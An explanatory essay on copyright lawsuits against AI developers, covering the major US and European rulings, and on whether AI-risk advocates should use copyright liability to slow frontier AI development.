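# Copyright liability as a constraint on frontier AI development, and its effects on safety

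## How copyright liability reaches AI developers

Copyright gives creators of books, news articles, music, pictures and software the exclusive right to copy their works and to let others copy them. AI companies train their models on enormous collections of such works, and never asked permission to use much of that material. Since 2023, authors and publishers in the United States have sued OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Google, among others, seeking payment and control over their work. The suits also interest people who worry that AI is advancing too fast for anyone to make it safe. A company that has to pay for its training data, delete it or take a model off the market might advance more slowly, but people who fear catastrophic harm from AI disagree over whether that would reduce the danger.

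Copyright liability is the legal duty to pay damages, stop the use, or destroy copies after using protected works without permission or a valid exception. The claim belongs to the rights holder, the owner of the copyright, which is often a publisher, record label or studio rather than the person who made the work. A developer can avoid liability by obtaining a training licence, which is permission, paid or free, to use works for training. The safety debate is mostly about frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. The training data of an open-weight model may still be secret.

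### Where the copying happens

US law gives copyright holders the exclusive rights to reproduce their works and to distribute copies to the public, among others. An AI developer could infringe those rights at five points.

A developer first has to acquire the works by scraping websites, downloading books from pirate sites known as shadow libraries, or buying printed books and scanning them. Each method makes a copy. The developer then stores the works, sometimes for years and without having decided how to use them. Training makes more copies, although users never see them. Software cuts the text into small units, feeds them through the model and adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next unit a little better.

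Developers may also face liability for what their models output. A model can sometimes reproduce passages of its training text nearly word for word because its parameters have stored them, which researchers call memorisation. A chatbot can also fetch a live web page and repeat parts of it in an answer, which doesn't depend on training. If a model's parameters hold memorised text, a rights holder can also argue that anyone who distributes the parameters is distributing copies of that text. This argument matters most for open-weight models, and none of the three main US rulings on training settles it.

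### Fair use

Not every unlicensed copy infringes. Fair use, which section 107 of the US Copyright Act sets out, permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism, news reporting, teaching and research. The party that relies on it carries the burden of proof. Judges weigh four factors:

- Purpose and character of the use. A commercial use counts against the copier. A transformative use, one that serves a new purpose instead of standing in for the original, counts in the copier's favour.
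- Nature of the work. Factual works get weaker protection than novels or songs.
- Amount taken, judged against what the purpose required.
- Effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

Courts can consider other factors, and no single factor has to decide a case. In AI disputes, the parties argue mostly about purpose and market effect. Rights holders have alleged several kinds of market harm. A product may replace the original outright. Unlicensed training may cost them licence fees. Or a model may produce so many competing books or articles that the originals sell less well, even though no output copies any of them, which lawyers call market dilution.

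In May 2025 the US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, took a middle position on whether AI training is fair use. According to the Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), an article from the newspaper's automated newsroom, the Office thinks non-commercial research that does not reproduce works in its outputs is likely to be fair use, and copying pirated works to make competing content is unlikely to be. Most commercial training falls between these two cases.

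### Damages, injunctions and destruction orders

A rights holder who wins can claim actual losses and the infringer's profits. Both are hard to prove when one book is among millions in a training set. The rights holder can instead choose statutory damages under section 504(c) of the Copyright Act, which require no proof of loss. The court sets these at between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work. It can award up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful, and as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to know that it was infringing.

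Statutory damages are awarded for each work infringed, not each copy made, so the total grows with the number of works. In the New York litigation against OpenAI, news publishers assert 10.8 million works and seek damages for each article, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Damages would total about $8.1 billion at the statutory minimum, $324 billion at the ordinary maximum, and about $1.6 trillion at the maximum for wilful infringement. These figures are not forecasts, since a finding of fair use would reduce them to zero and two statutory provisions could lower them. Section 412 generally bars statutory damages unless the owner registered the work before the infringement began. Section 504(c) treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, so a defendant could argue that each newspaper issue, rather than each article,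 counts as one work.

Besides awarding money, a court can order an infringer to stop, under Section 502. Under the Supreme Court's test in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case that courts have since followed in copyright, the plaintiff must first show that damages would not repair the harm and that an injunction would not go against the public interest. Section 503 lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles used to reproduce them. It is unsettled whether a trained model can count as either. Having to delete a frontier model would cost a developer far more than having to delete a folder of books.

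### What the courts have decided about training

The three most important rulings so far all came at summary judgment, when a judge decides a question without a trial because the key facts are not in dispute.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the developer of the Claude models over books that it had copied for training. On 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup in San Francisco ruled that training on the books was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair use, partly because he compared it to a person reading books and later writing something new. He ruled that scanning printed books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, because the company destroyed the paper copies and did not share the scans. But he held that fair use did not cover the pirated library copies, because Anthropic could have bought the books and had kept them in a permanent "central library", even after deciding not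 to train on some of them. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) points out that this reasoning let the judge avoid deciding whether a developer may pirate a book solely to train on it.

Anthropic settled the claims over pirated copies for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The fund pays about $3,000 per work before fees and costs, which implies roughly half a million works. The payment per work is four times the statutory minimum and a fiftieth of the maximum for wilful infringement. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files and the copies it made from them. The authors gave up only claims about copying up to 25 August 2025 and kept any claims about what Claude produces. The settlement sets no precedent, so another developer with a pirated collection cannot rely on it.

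Two days after Alsup's ruling, and in the same federal district, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors had sued over Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, which Meta had trained on books from a shadow library. Chhabria ruled for Meta, but made clear that he did so because the authors had offered no meaningful evidence that Llama would dilute the market for their books. He suggested that plaintiffs with better evidence would often win, and that companies would then generally need to pay for what they copy. His remarks are not binding, but future plaintiffs now know what to prove, and well-funded ones can pay for surveys of sales or expert testimony on machine-written books.

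An appeals court first took up AI training in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, on 29 September 2026. ROSS, a legal-research start-up that has since closed, wanted to compete with Thomson Reuters' research service, Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judicial opinion. ROSS hired a contractor to prepare about 25,000 training memoranda. These used headnotes to frame legal questions and paired each question with passages from opinions, labelled by how well they answered it. According to Mondaq, ROSS then converted the memoranda into data to train its search engine to pick out relevant passages. The search engine never showed the headnotes to users.

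The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that 2,243 headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair. The purpose of the use counted against ROSS because its tool did the same job as Westlaw. The court accepted that intermediate copying can be lawful when a developer has no other way to reach unprotected material, but ROSS could have worked from the opinions themselves, which are free. The National Law Review quotes the court: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." Only the nature of the work favoured ROSS, because it was more factual than fictional. The court also found market harm, both to Westlaw's existing business and to a developing market in headnotes as AI training data.

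In footnote 7 of the opinion, the court limited the ruling's reach by distinguishing ROSS's tool, which could only return existing passages, from generative models, which can produce original expression. This leaves developers such as OpenAI room to argue that their purpose is more transformative than ROSS's was, although the court did not say that training a generative model is fair use.

The finding about a licensing market is harder for generative developers to set aside, and it conflicts with the two California rulings, as Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) explains. Alsup held that copyright does not entitle authors to a market in training licences. Chhabria thought it circular to count lost licence fees against a developer, because the developer owes a fee only if the use is not fair. The Third Circuit counted the lost market without addressing the circularity. Baker Botts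 suggests reconciling the decisions by treating lost fees as relevant only once a court has found that the use is not transformative. If later courts adopt that reading, generative developers would be largely safe from the licensing argument, and market dilution would become the main threat to them.

On 2 December 2026, the Third Circuit declined to rehear the case (Moreno, 2026, *3rd Circ. Won't Rehear Ross' Westlaw AI Copyright Appeal*). Its decision binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, whereas the California rulings bind no other judges.

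### The OpenAI litigation in New York

The largest open case is *In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, sued OpenAI in September 2023, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 a federal panel sent a dozen such suits to Stein's court. The defendants argue that their models learn from works instead of reproducing them. The publishers answer that OpenAI copied their articles without a licence to build products that compete with them.

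On 4 September 2026 OpenAI asked Stein to rule in its favour without a trial in the news cases and in the authors' case, where it filed its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The authors filed their own motion the next day. In the news cases OpenAI contends that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, is fair use. It argues separately that the tool ChatGPT uses to read live web pages is covered by fair use or by an implied licence from any site that did not opt out.

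Stein could well reach different answers to these questions. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, urged roughly this in a brief supporting neither side, arguing that training was probably fair use but that reproducing fetched pages in answers probably is not. Its brief was one of 56 from outside parties that Stein allowed on 6 November. The US government has filed in support of fair use. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein had not yet ruled as of 11 November.

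Stein already decided some narrower points in a December 2025 ruling, which Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* discusses. He allowed claims that ChatGPT's outputs infringe copyright to proceed. He also held that a crawler does not break the law against circumventing technical protections merely by ignoring robots.txt, the file where a website lists what automated visitors should not access.

In the newest development, the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit revived Raw Story's suit against OpenAI on 4 December 2026, after a lower court had dismissed it. The news site claims that OpenAI violated section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 when it extracted the text of articles for training. That section forbids anyone to strip a work of its title, author's name or licence terms while knowing that this will help infringement. According to the plaintiff's own account,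 Raw Story (2026), the court found that the site had plausibly shown standing to sue and should have a chance to amend its complaint. The court did not rule on the merits.

Programmers in California had lost a similar claim in September, alleging that AI coding assistants reproduced their code without names or licence terms. The Ninth Circuit held that generating text without a credit differs from removing the credit from an existing copy, as Khurana & Khurana's *Generated, Not Copied* (2026) explains. Plaintiffs may therefore do better under this statute if they challenge the preparation of training data rather than the outputs.

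### How liability could slow a developer

Copyright liability most obviously affects AI developers by using up money, through damages, settlements, legal fees and licence fees, that could have paid for computing power or staff. Even a licence from a single supplier can be expensive. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, valued News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI at more than $250 million. Such costs slow a developer only if it cannot easily raise the money, so the same fee can stop a start-up but barely affect a large company.

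A developer can also lose data if a court orders it to destroy a collection or a rights holder refuses a licence at any price. The effect can be limited in practice. Under the *Bartz* settlement, Anthropic had to delete pirated files but not the models it had already trained. Alsup's ruling also left it free to buy printed books and scan them, so it could pay to replace any lost books that were still on sale.

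Delay and uncertainty can affect a developer even if it wins. Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in 2020, and the appeal ended more than six years later. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that in New York, Stein upheld an order that OpenAI hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. Such demands take up engineers' and executives' time. While the law is unsettled, investors also have to guess a training set's final cost. A cautious company may delay a release or choose a smaller dataset, while a bold one may train first and settle later, which is roughly what Anthropic did.

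Forced withdrawal would be the most drastic route. A court could forbid a company to offer a model or order the company to destroy it, and the developer would have to retrain on other data. None of the generative AI rulings described above required a model's withdrawal, but even a small chance of losing its main product gives a developer a reason to settle. An injunction would have less effect on an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

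All of these effects on the pace of AI are incidental. Copyright protects authors to give them a reason to write, and none of the four fair-use factors concerns harm a model could do to anyone other than a rights holder. A developer that trains on licensed works and old books out of copyright owes no damages, however dangerous its model may be. Sher Tremonte similarly observes that Anthropic's exposure in *Bartz* grew with the number of books it had pirated, not with the sophistication of its technology. Judges can consider the public interest to some extent when they decide on injunctions and, as the Third Circuit did, when they weigh the public benefits of the copying, but none of these three rulings weighed the risk of catastrophe. If anything, the case law on the purpose of the copying favors more capable systems for now, since ROSS lost with a search engine that did not generate text,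 while Anthropic and Meta won on training with general-purpose models that did.

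## The case for using copyright to slow AI

Some people who campaign or work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI want to use copyright to slow its development. They think lawsuits and licence fees could give researchers more time to learn how to keep advanced systems under human control, and that courts could slow AI companies without waiting for new legislation.

### Why slow AI at all

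The general argument for delay comes from Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, complained that people who feared extinction from AI would attempt extremely hard technical solutions but dismissed the idea of delaying the technology. By slowing down AI, she meant slowing progress in general, moving people and money away from the riskiest work, or halting some kinds of work until researchers could show they were safe. Copyright liability could mainly slow progress in general.

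Grace spends much of the essay arguing that technologies are often delayed. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have also held back from cloning humans, without any explicit agreement that Grace knew of. Even small obstacles can delay a technology for years. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that the economic pressure behind a valuable technology is weaker than people tend to think.

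Grace uses a simple game to answer the usual objection that if one country or company slows down, a less careful rival will win. Two players each decide whether to build a weapon. A player loses one unit by building, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Each player then does better by building, whatever the other does. But suppose that if either player builds, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed and both players lose ten units. A player who builds alone now expects to lose one unit, because the equal chances of gaining ten and losing ten cancel out. A player who holds back loses nothing if the other also holds back. If the other builds, a player loses ten units on average by holding back and six by building. Each player therefore does best by copying the other. With these payoffs, building is always better if the chance of destruction is below 45%,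 and holding back is always better if it is above 90%.

Grace invented the numbers to illustrate that a rival's existence doesn't automatically make racing sensible. Copyright fits the game imperfectly because both players have to hold back, and a court can restrain only the companies within its jurisdiction.

Grace argues that even a delay of a year or two could be worthwhile. Researchers could do more safety work, relations between governments might improve, and public opinion can change quickly, as it did at the start of the Covid pandemic. She acknowledges that moving faster might be safer in some circumstances. For example, safety research may work better on more advanced systems, in which case it would make sense to save any delay for later. She tentatively favored slowing AI in the near term.

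Grace doesn't discuss copyright, but two of her arguments apply to it. She thinks obstruction takes little understanding, since ignorant regulators slow things down every day without meaning to. On that view, a judge who has never considered AI catastrophe can still delay AI, though critics such as Matthew Barnett dispute this. She also points out that people outside the AI-safety community have a stake in the matter and can act on it themselves, and authors who sue for their own reasons are an example.

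### Licensing as a brake

Also in 2022, a contributor to an online forum about AI safety asked whether donors should pay for copyright suits. Companies trained their models on large amounts of unlicensed data. The contributor reasoned that if courts required licences, companies would have less data, their models would improve more slowly, and safety researchers would gain time. Artists already objected to DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, but lawsuits in the United States are expensive. A wealthy backer could fund the artists' suits, as the investor Peter Thiel funded litigation against the news site Gawker.

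One reader enjoyed the idea that big technology companies might save humanity by having to obey the intellectual property rules they had long defended. Others doubted the approach because they expected courts to rule that training was transformative, and thought a licensing requirement would favour giant companies and countries with little respect for the law. One called an indirect ban "evil" and said that anyone who wanted to ban such models should say so.

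Another reply was that developers with less data might turn from language models to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to achieve a goal. Reinforcement learning needs less copyrighted material, and the respondent thought that systems trained only this way would be more dangerous. Frontier developers now use both methods on the same models, so the choice is less stark than it looked in 2022, but a shortage of text could still lead them to rely more on reinforcement learning.

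### Ellen's plan to fund lawsuits

Remmelt Ellen, co-founder of AI Safety Camp, a programme for people new to AI-safety research, tried to put the idea into practice. In mid-2023 he applied for money on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to fund, to set up an organisation that would help communities sue AI companies. Ellen believed researchers would need many decades to learn to control advanced AI, if they could do it at all, while companies were scaling up their models much faster. He thought court orders against the companies would give researchers time to catch up, or to establish that control is impossible.

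He also wanted to challenge harmful uses of AI and pollution from computing, but he started with data. By his count, more than 25 organisations were already acting for people whose data AI companies had taken, and he thought violations were fairly easy to prove, particularly in the EU. He asked for only $40,000, to pay himself for six months. Further donations could pay for preparing a European copyright case ($45,000) or for two legal experts to spend four weeks comparing possible cases in Europe ($48,000).

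Later that year Ellen drafted a plan specifically to support creators. It relied on existing laws on copyright, privacy and child protection. He reasoned that plaintiffs could enforce these immediately, while new AI laws might take a year or two to pass. This was optimistic, because the Authors Guild's 2023 suit against OpenAI was still undecided three years later.

Ellen also expected AI companies to weaken any new rules. OpenAI, for instance, had lobbied against classing its GPT models as "high risk". He argued that in court, the most a company can do is try not to lose. One reader replied that hardly any restrictions on scaling existed, so weak rules could not make matters worse. Ellen answered that weak rules might displace stricter ones that governments would otherwise have passed.

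But companies can lobby over copyright too. In 2025 Meta, Google and OpenAI urged the White House to make clear that training is fair use, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry. The US government has since supported fair use in the OpenAI litigation.

Another advantage, in Ellen's view, is that lawsuits focus on specific harm. A judge can decide whether a company copied a novelist's books, and what harm this did, without having to decide whether AI could cause human extinction. He hoped this would avoid the ideological quarrels around AI regulation and ease the hostility between AI-risk advocates and researchers who study AI's present harms. But this focus also limits what plaintiffs can win, and Anthropic kept its models after *Bartz*.

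Ellen thought that creators and their supporters had too little money to sue, and that AI-safety donors could provide it. Funding now looks like less of a problem for large copyright suits in the United States. The New York Times can pay for its own lawyers, and class-action lawyers can take their fees from a settlement. Obsolete described the legal team that sued Anthropic as "top-tier". Donors might make more difference in Europe, or in cases too small to attract such firms.

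Ellen took the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, as a model for how litigation could work. He wrote that while Congress argued over climate policy, the Sierra Club sued one coal plant after another over any violation it could find, which stopped coal power from expanding under the Trump administration.

A reader defended the plan with a similar comparison. An environmental group wants to stop a coal plant that lacks proper planning permission, and the neighbours are suing because the plant would spoil their view. The group cares about carbon emissions, whereas the neighbours would accept the plant elsewhere. The reader thought the group would still be "insane" not to support the neighbours, because their lawsuits would delay the project and make it more expensive, a new site would be hard to find, and the neighbours would do most of the work.

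The strength of this comparison depends on how hard it is to find another site. For an AI developer, the equivalent is another lawful source of text, such as the printed books that Anthropic bought and scanned. A developer that switches to such a source satisfies the copyright complaint and can build the same model.

Another reader, who wanted a worldwide halt to frontier development, argued that fair royalties might satisfy most creators without reducing the risk of extinction. The reader also thought lawsuits were too slow, and offered to contribute if any could finish within 6 to 12 months. Ellen replied that a fee alone would not satisfy creators, who wanted companies to ask for their consent. He thought a worldwide halt would take even longer than lawsuits, since governments took from 1946 to 1968 to reach a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. He added that many lawsuits could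 proceed at once, each involving only a few people.

### Bad precedents and lost friends

Losing a lawsuit can leave plaintiffs worse off, since later judges may follow the decision. Ellen called this a strong point when a reader raised it, and he had already warned in his funding request that a poorly prepared case could set a bad precedent. He thought that artists suing over the image generator Stable Diffusion had made technical mistakes, such as calling its outputs "mosaics". He wanted to prepare the European case carefully before filing it. European judges are also freer to depart from earlier decisions, although he acknowledged that they still consult those decisions.

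Meta won *Kadrey v. Meta* because, in Judge Chhabria's words, the authors "made the wrong arguments". But the Copyright Alliance, which represents creators, said the ruling "basically provided a roadmap" for others, according to Transformer's *The AI copyright question has no easy answers*. Judge Alsup's decision on training is less useful to future plaintiffs, because he rejected the theory of market harm put forward by the authors in that case, not just their evidence for it.

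Lawsuits could also alienate people inside the companies who sympathise with AI-risk advocates. One reader feared that nuisance suits would persuade these people that advocates were acting in bad faith, and expected the suits to achieve too little to justify the damage. A critic on Manifund asked how suing companies could cause less conflict than cooperating with them, and argued that cooperation had earned advocates trust and some direct influence over decisions.

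Ellen replied that years of cooperation had helped the companies grow and left advocates with few ways to restrain them. He said animal-welfare organisations win binding commitments by exposing companies' failings and increasing public pressure. The reader who had worried about nuisance suits agreed that working from the inside had not been enough and wanted to combine it with outside pressure.

Grace had already rejected the idea that seeking delay betrays AI researchers. Many of them fear catastrophe themselves, she argued, so caution serves their interests too. She accepted that companies might retaliate, but thought people should call this a risk of punishment, not a reason to feel disloyal. The risk is smaller when AI-risk advocates have no part in a lawsuit. Authors, newspapers and music companies have brought the major copyright cases to protect their own interests, so advocates would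 endanger their relationships mainly by funding such cases, as Ellen proposed.

### What became of the plan

Ellen's project does not appear to have produced its own lawsuit. On Manifund, one commenter offered him $500, mainly to support his willingness to criticise his own community.

Rights holders in Europe sued anyway. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI in November 2024 and the music generator Suno in January 2025, according to SAA, a European association of authors' societies. The Munich Regional Court, a court of first instance, then held Suno liable for training on protected music, storing it and reproducing it, according to CEPIC's *AI litigation in Europe* (July 2026). CEPIC, a trade association for picture agencies, welcomed the ruling. The outcome is close to what Ellen wanted for creators, but a music generator is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

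Another German case casts doubt on his claim that commercial text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works, is illegal in the EU. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that compiles datasets for training image generators. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI and Copyright Case Tracker*, an appeal court held that EU exceptions for text and data mining also apply to AI training, including a general exception that is not limited to scientific research. Rights holders can opt out of the general exception, but the court required them to use a form that machines can read and act on. Kneschke has appealed to Germany's Federal Supreme Court.

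In the United States, the journalist John Carreyrou and other authors opted out of the Anthropic settlement and sued six AI companies. eWEEK's *Pulitzer Winner Sues 6 AI Giants for Billions Over Copyright* suggests that a victory could force companies to buy expensive licences and slow innovation. Luke Kim, then a law student at Temple University, goes further in *Copyright Law* and calls copyright the only effective cause of action for slowing generative AI. He worries that the technology is outpacing legal safeguards and public debate.

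PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, still defended the approach in 2026. It recommends banning training on copyrighted material, and says this would help with copyright problems and slow both the growth of inequality and progress towards superintelligence. Such a ban could affect far more data than a few lawsuits could, but it would probably require new legislation in countries where courts allow such training. It would then lose the advantage that Ellen saw in enforcing existing law.

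### Time, numbers and open release

Supporters of using copyright to slow AI may argue that liability delays AI development, reduces the number of developers, or discourages open release. People often conflate these claims, but each could be true without the others, and each effect would improve safety only under certain conditions.

Delaying AI improves safety only if liability slows the companies closest to dangerous capabilities, because slowing only their weaker competitors would not postpone dangerous systems. Researchers and governments also have to use the extra time well, and less careful developers elsewhere must not catch up. The delay must not create a large overhang, a stock of unused capacity that allows a sudden jump in capability when a restriction ends. For example, a company waiting for permission to use a dataset could keep buying chips, then train a much larger model once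 it gets permission.

Much of the argument that liability reduces the number of developers comes from opponents of strict copyright. EFF, a digital-rights organisation, warns that broad licensing requirements could shut out small developers and entrench the largest companies. An AI-risk advocate might welcome this because regulators would have fewer companies to supervise, and those companies could agree on precautions more easily and might feel less pressure to cut safety work to keep up. Having fewer developers would improve safety only if those remaining were at least as careful as the ones that dropped out and raced each other less intensely.

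Copyright liability doesn't favor careful developers. In July 2025, when Judge Alsup allowed authors to sue Anthropic as a class, Obsolete estimated that damages could run from $1.5 billion to a theoretical maximum of $750 billion. Anthropic had less capital than OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI. It presented itself as the industry's safe choice, and Obsolete thought it had tried harder than some richer rivals to avoid using books without payment, having spent millions on printed copies since 2024. Several readers of the article doubted that the case would bankrupt Anthropic, and the company survived. But days after the class ruling, its chief executive told staff that it would seek investment from Gulf states, despite earlier misgivings. Obsolete noted the timing but did not show that the lawsuit caused the decision. If legal costs add to the pressure to raise money, a developer may turn to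 investors it would rather avoid instead of slowing down.

Some evidence supports the claim about open release. COMMUNIA's *New study* (2026) presents research by Centrum Cyfrowe and Open Future, which found that copyright restrictions and legal uncertainty constrain open-source and public AI developers in Europe. COMMUNIA regards this as an obstacle to the EU's digital independence. These constraints would make AI safer only if open-weight models added substantially to the danger, for instance because nobody can recall them after release, and if this danger outweighed the models' value to safety researchers. Liability would also have to deter the developers of the most capable open models, without others abroad taking their place. Many of the European projects are publicly funded academic consortia, which are unlikely to build the most dangerous systems. Meta, which has far greater resources,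 won its fair-use case over Llama.

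## The case against it from people worried about AI risk

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe think that using copyright to slow AI could make one more likely. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, made the main argument in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* (2022). Artists had just protested en masse against AI-generated pictures on ArtStation, a site where they display their work, and a few people were reportedly planning to hire a lobbyist to push for stricter copyright law. Some of Barnett's friends wanted to work with the campaigners because this might slow AI. Barnett called the campaigners "neo-luddites", after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. One commenter objected that the label implies an irrational fear of technology.

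Barnett sympathised with many of Grace's arguments for delay, and he agreed that extra time to reflect and experiment is good if nothing else changes. He saw little harm in telling the artists, "I agree with delaying AI, but not for that reason." But he worried that people would help to pass the artists' preferred laws on the grounds that any delay is better than none. He thought this might be slightly dishonest, and he expected it to backfire.

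He reasoned that AI development depends on several inputs, so blocking one changes what kind of AI people build as well as when. A law written to protect artists' incomes would slow the dangerous parts of AI only by coincidence, and it might then be hard to replace with a better one. It could also deprive researchers of data they need for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

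In a comment, David Manheim complained that the post discouraged cooperation without saying when cooperation is harmful. Barnett admitted he had been vague. He said he would not fund the artists' lobbying, for instance, but was not asking anyone to avoid the artists altogether.

### Blocking one input

Barnett lists the main inputs to AI development as compute (the processing power used for training), data and algorithms. If a law restricts data, companies can still buy more chips and improve their algorithms.

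In the comments on *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* (2026), the essay's author argues that limiting the supply of chips would slow language models more than robots, because robot developers are mainly short of data. But the author adds that developers can generate robot data in simulations, which need a lot of computing power. Computing power can therefore partly make up for a shortage of data. A company without access to books could similarly spend more on generating artificial text, so a limit on data may slow it less than the amount of lost text suggests.

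Blocking access to training data can also create an overhang, because chips get cheaper and algorithms improve in the meantime. Once the restriction ends, capabilities may jump before anyone has had time to test intermediate systems.

Barnett wrote in a 2023 essay on pausing AI that the price of computation has historically halved every two to three years. By one estimate, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result in computer vision roughly every nine months. If both trends applied to language models, after three years a developer could do 32 to 45 times as much effective training for the same money.

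A copyright restriction would probably produce a much smaller jump. Developers would keep training on whatever they could lawfully use, so they would already have most of the benefit of better chips and algorithms. Licences also tend to restore access one collection at a time. A sudden jump is more likely if Congress or the Supreme Court declares all training lawful after years of restriction. Barnett said overhang was not his main objection.

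### Rules aimed at something else

He mainly objected that copyright restrictions are poorly targeted. He favours differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, instead of slowing or speeding up everything. A government could do this by restricting the training of the most capable models while funding research on detecting deception by AI. Artists have no reason to design copyright law around that distinction.

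Stephen Casper, an AI-safety researcher, replied that a rule can slow dangerous work without being designed for safety. He argued that copyright laws that made image generators harder to develop and sell would slow research that might later contribute to more dangerous systems, and would reduce the income of companies that also build such systems. The laws could also set legal precedents for other kinds of AI. He added that Barnett had misidentified the main harm from image generators, which Casper thought was fake sexual images used for harassment and blackmail rather than the copying of artists' styles.

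Casper also thought Barnett was attacking a position nobody held. People can work with artists on a particular policy without adopting the artists' whole programme. Lauro Langosco similarly expected a successful alliance to look for shared interests and push for those. *We are fighting a shared battle*, an essay on an online forum, goes further, claiming that AI's present harms and its existential risks have the same political source, the power of the companies developing it. Even if that is true, a policy that weakens those companies could leave the most dangerous research unaffected.

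Jaime Sevilla wanted to judge the artists' likely demands one at a time. He thought that labels on AI-generated content would be slightly good for safety. He was undecided about denying copyright to AI-generated images, requiring creators' consent before training, and pressing social media sites to show less AI content. He also warned that stronger copyright could speed up AI. In 2022 hardly anyone tried to sell carefully prepared training datasets, because copyright was so hard to enforce. If enforcement became easier, companies might invest in making better datasets. Rights holders now sell access to their archives, as News Corp does to OpenAI, but these deals cover existing articles, and Sevilla's prediction was about new datasets.

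At the time of this exchange, in 2022, the dispute was mostly about image generators, which few people considered an existential threat. The largest American lawsuits now involve OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so copyright liability falls on frontier developers more often than Barnett had reason to expect. It still applies equally to their dangerous and their protective work.

Poor targeting can also put careful developers at a disadvantage. One commenter quoted Rohin Shah, another AI-safety researcher, who feared that public pressure would restrict companies with safety teams while companies that dismissed the risk carried on. Chris Leong similarly worried that responsible projects in Western countries would be restricted while less responsible ones elsewhere continued.

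### Rules that are hard to replace

Barnett thought a bad rule could get in the way of a better one, because governments find it harder to change a regulatory system than to choose a good one at the start. He offered no evidence for this in 2022, but gave examples in 2023.

Barnett's *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) uses the example of another provision of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed with support from both parties. The provision forbids people to bypass the digital locks on copyrighted works, even when their later use of the work infringes no copyright. Critics say this discouraged cryptography research around the world and made computer systems less secure, while doing little to reduce piracy. Barnett acknowledged that the lesson for AI was unclear. Still, the case is close to his concern, because a law meant to protect copyright may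 have obstructed security research, and it remains in force after 28 years.

His other example was Germany's moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The government intended it to last three months, but it became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant. This shows that a temporary restriction can last, although people who want a long delay in AI development would find that encouraging.

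The strongest reply is that restrictions may come whether or not AI-risk advocates support them. A reader who had organised climate protests expected opposition to AI to grow as people lost their jobs. If the artists were as unreasonable as Barnett feared, they would push through bad laws anyway, and AI-risk advocates could improve those laws only by getting involved early. Another reader thought it foolish to expect an almost ideal law at the first attempt, and would support any proposal that was better than nothing after accounting for the risk of getting stuck with it.

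Barnett was also writing mainly about legislation. A settlement like Anthropic's binds only the parties, and Congress can override a court's interpretation of copyright law, so lawsuits are less likely than a new statute to entrench a bad rule. They could still entrench one indirectly if publishers came to depend on licence fees and fought any later reform.

### Data that might help alignment

Barnett's most specific worry was about data for alignment research. He imagined that Congress might let companies train commercial models only on very freely licensed material, such as works out of copyright. Under such a rule, a chatbot might resemble a person from more than 95 years ago, and a developer might be unable to use a dataset it thought would help with alignment. He couldn't say which data would help, but he thought this uncertainty was a reason not to impose arbitrary limits.

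Casper doubted that Congress would pass such a law. Another commenter pointed out that visual artists were asking for consent or payment and had not called for a ban on collecting ordinary text from the internet. That made Barnett's scenario look far-fetched in 2022, but it looks less so now that authors and news publishers have sued over the use of their text and PauseAI wants to ban training on copyrighted material.

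Quintin Pope, who works on alignment, supported Barnett's worry by arguing that language models acquire human values mainly by imitating what people write. If developers could use only a narrow range of writing, their models might imitate people less reliably and miss the subtler parts of human values. Pope also thought excluding many people's writing could be unfair, because those people would lose their chance to influence the values of the first AI systems that transform society.

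Sevilla thought that the data most useful for alignment was probably not public. It consisted of people's scores and direct feedback on a model's answers, which developers can collect themselves. Langosco similarly thought that a ban on training on users' conversations with chatbots might harm alignment, but that the artists' proposals were unlikely to cover those conversations. These replies do not refute Pope's argument, which was about the general text a model learns from before it receives any feedback.

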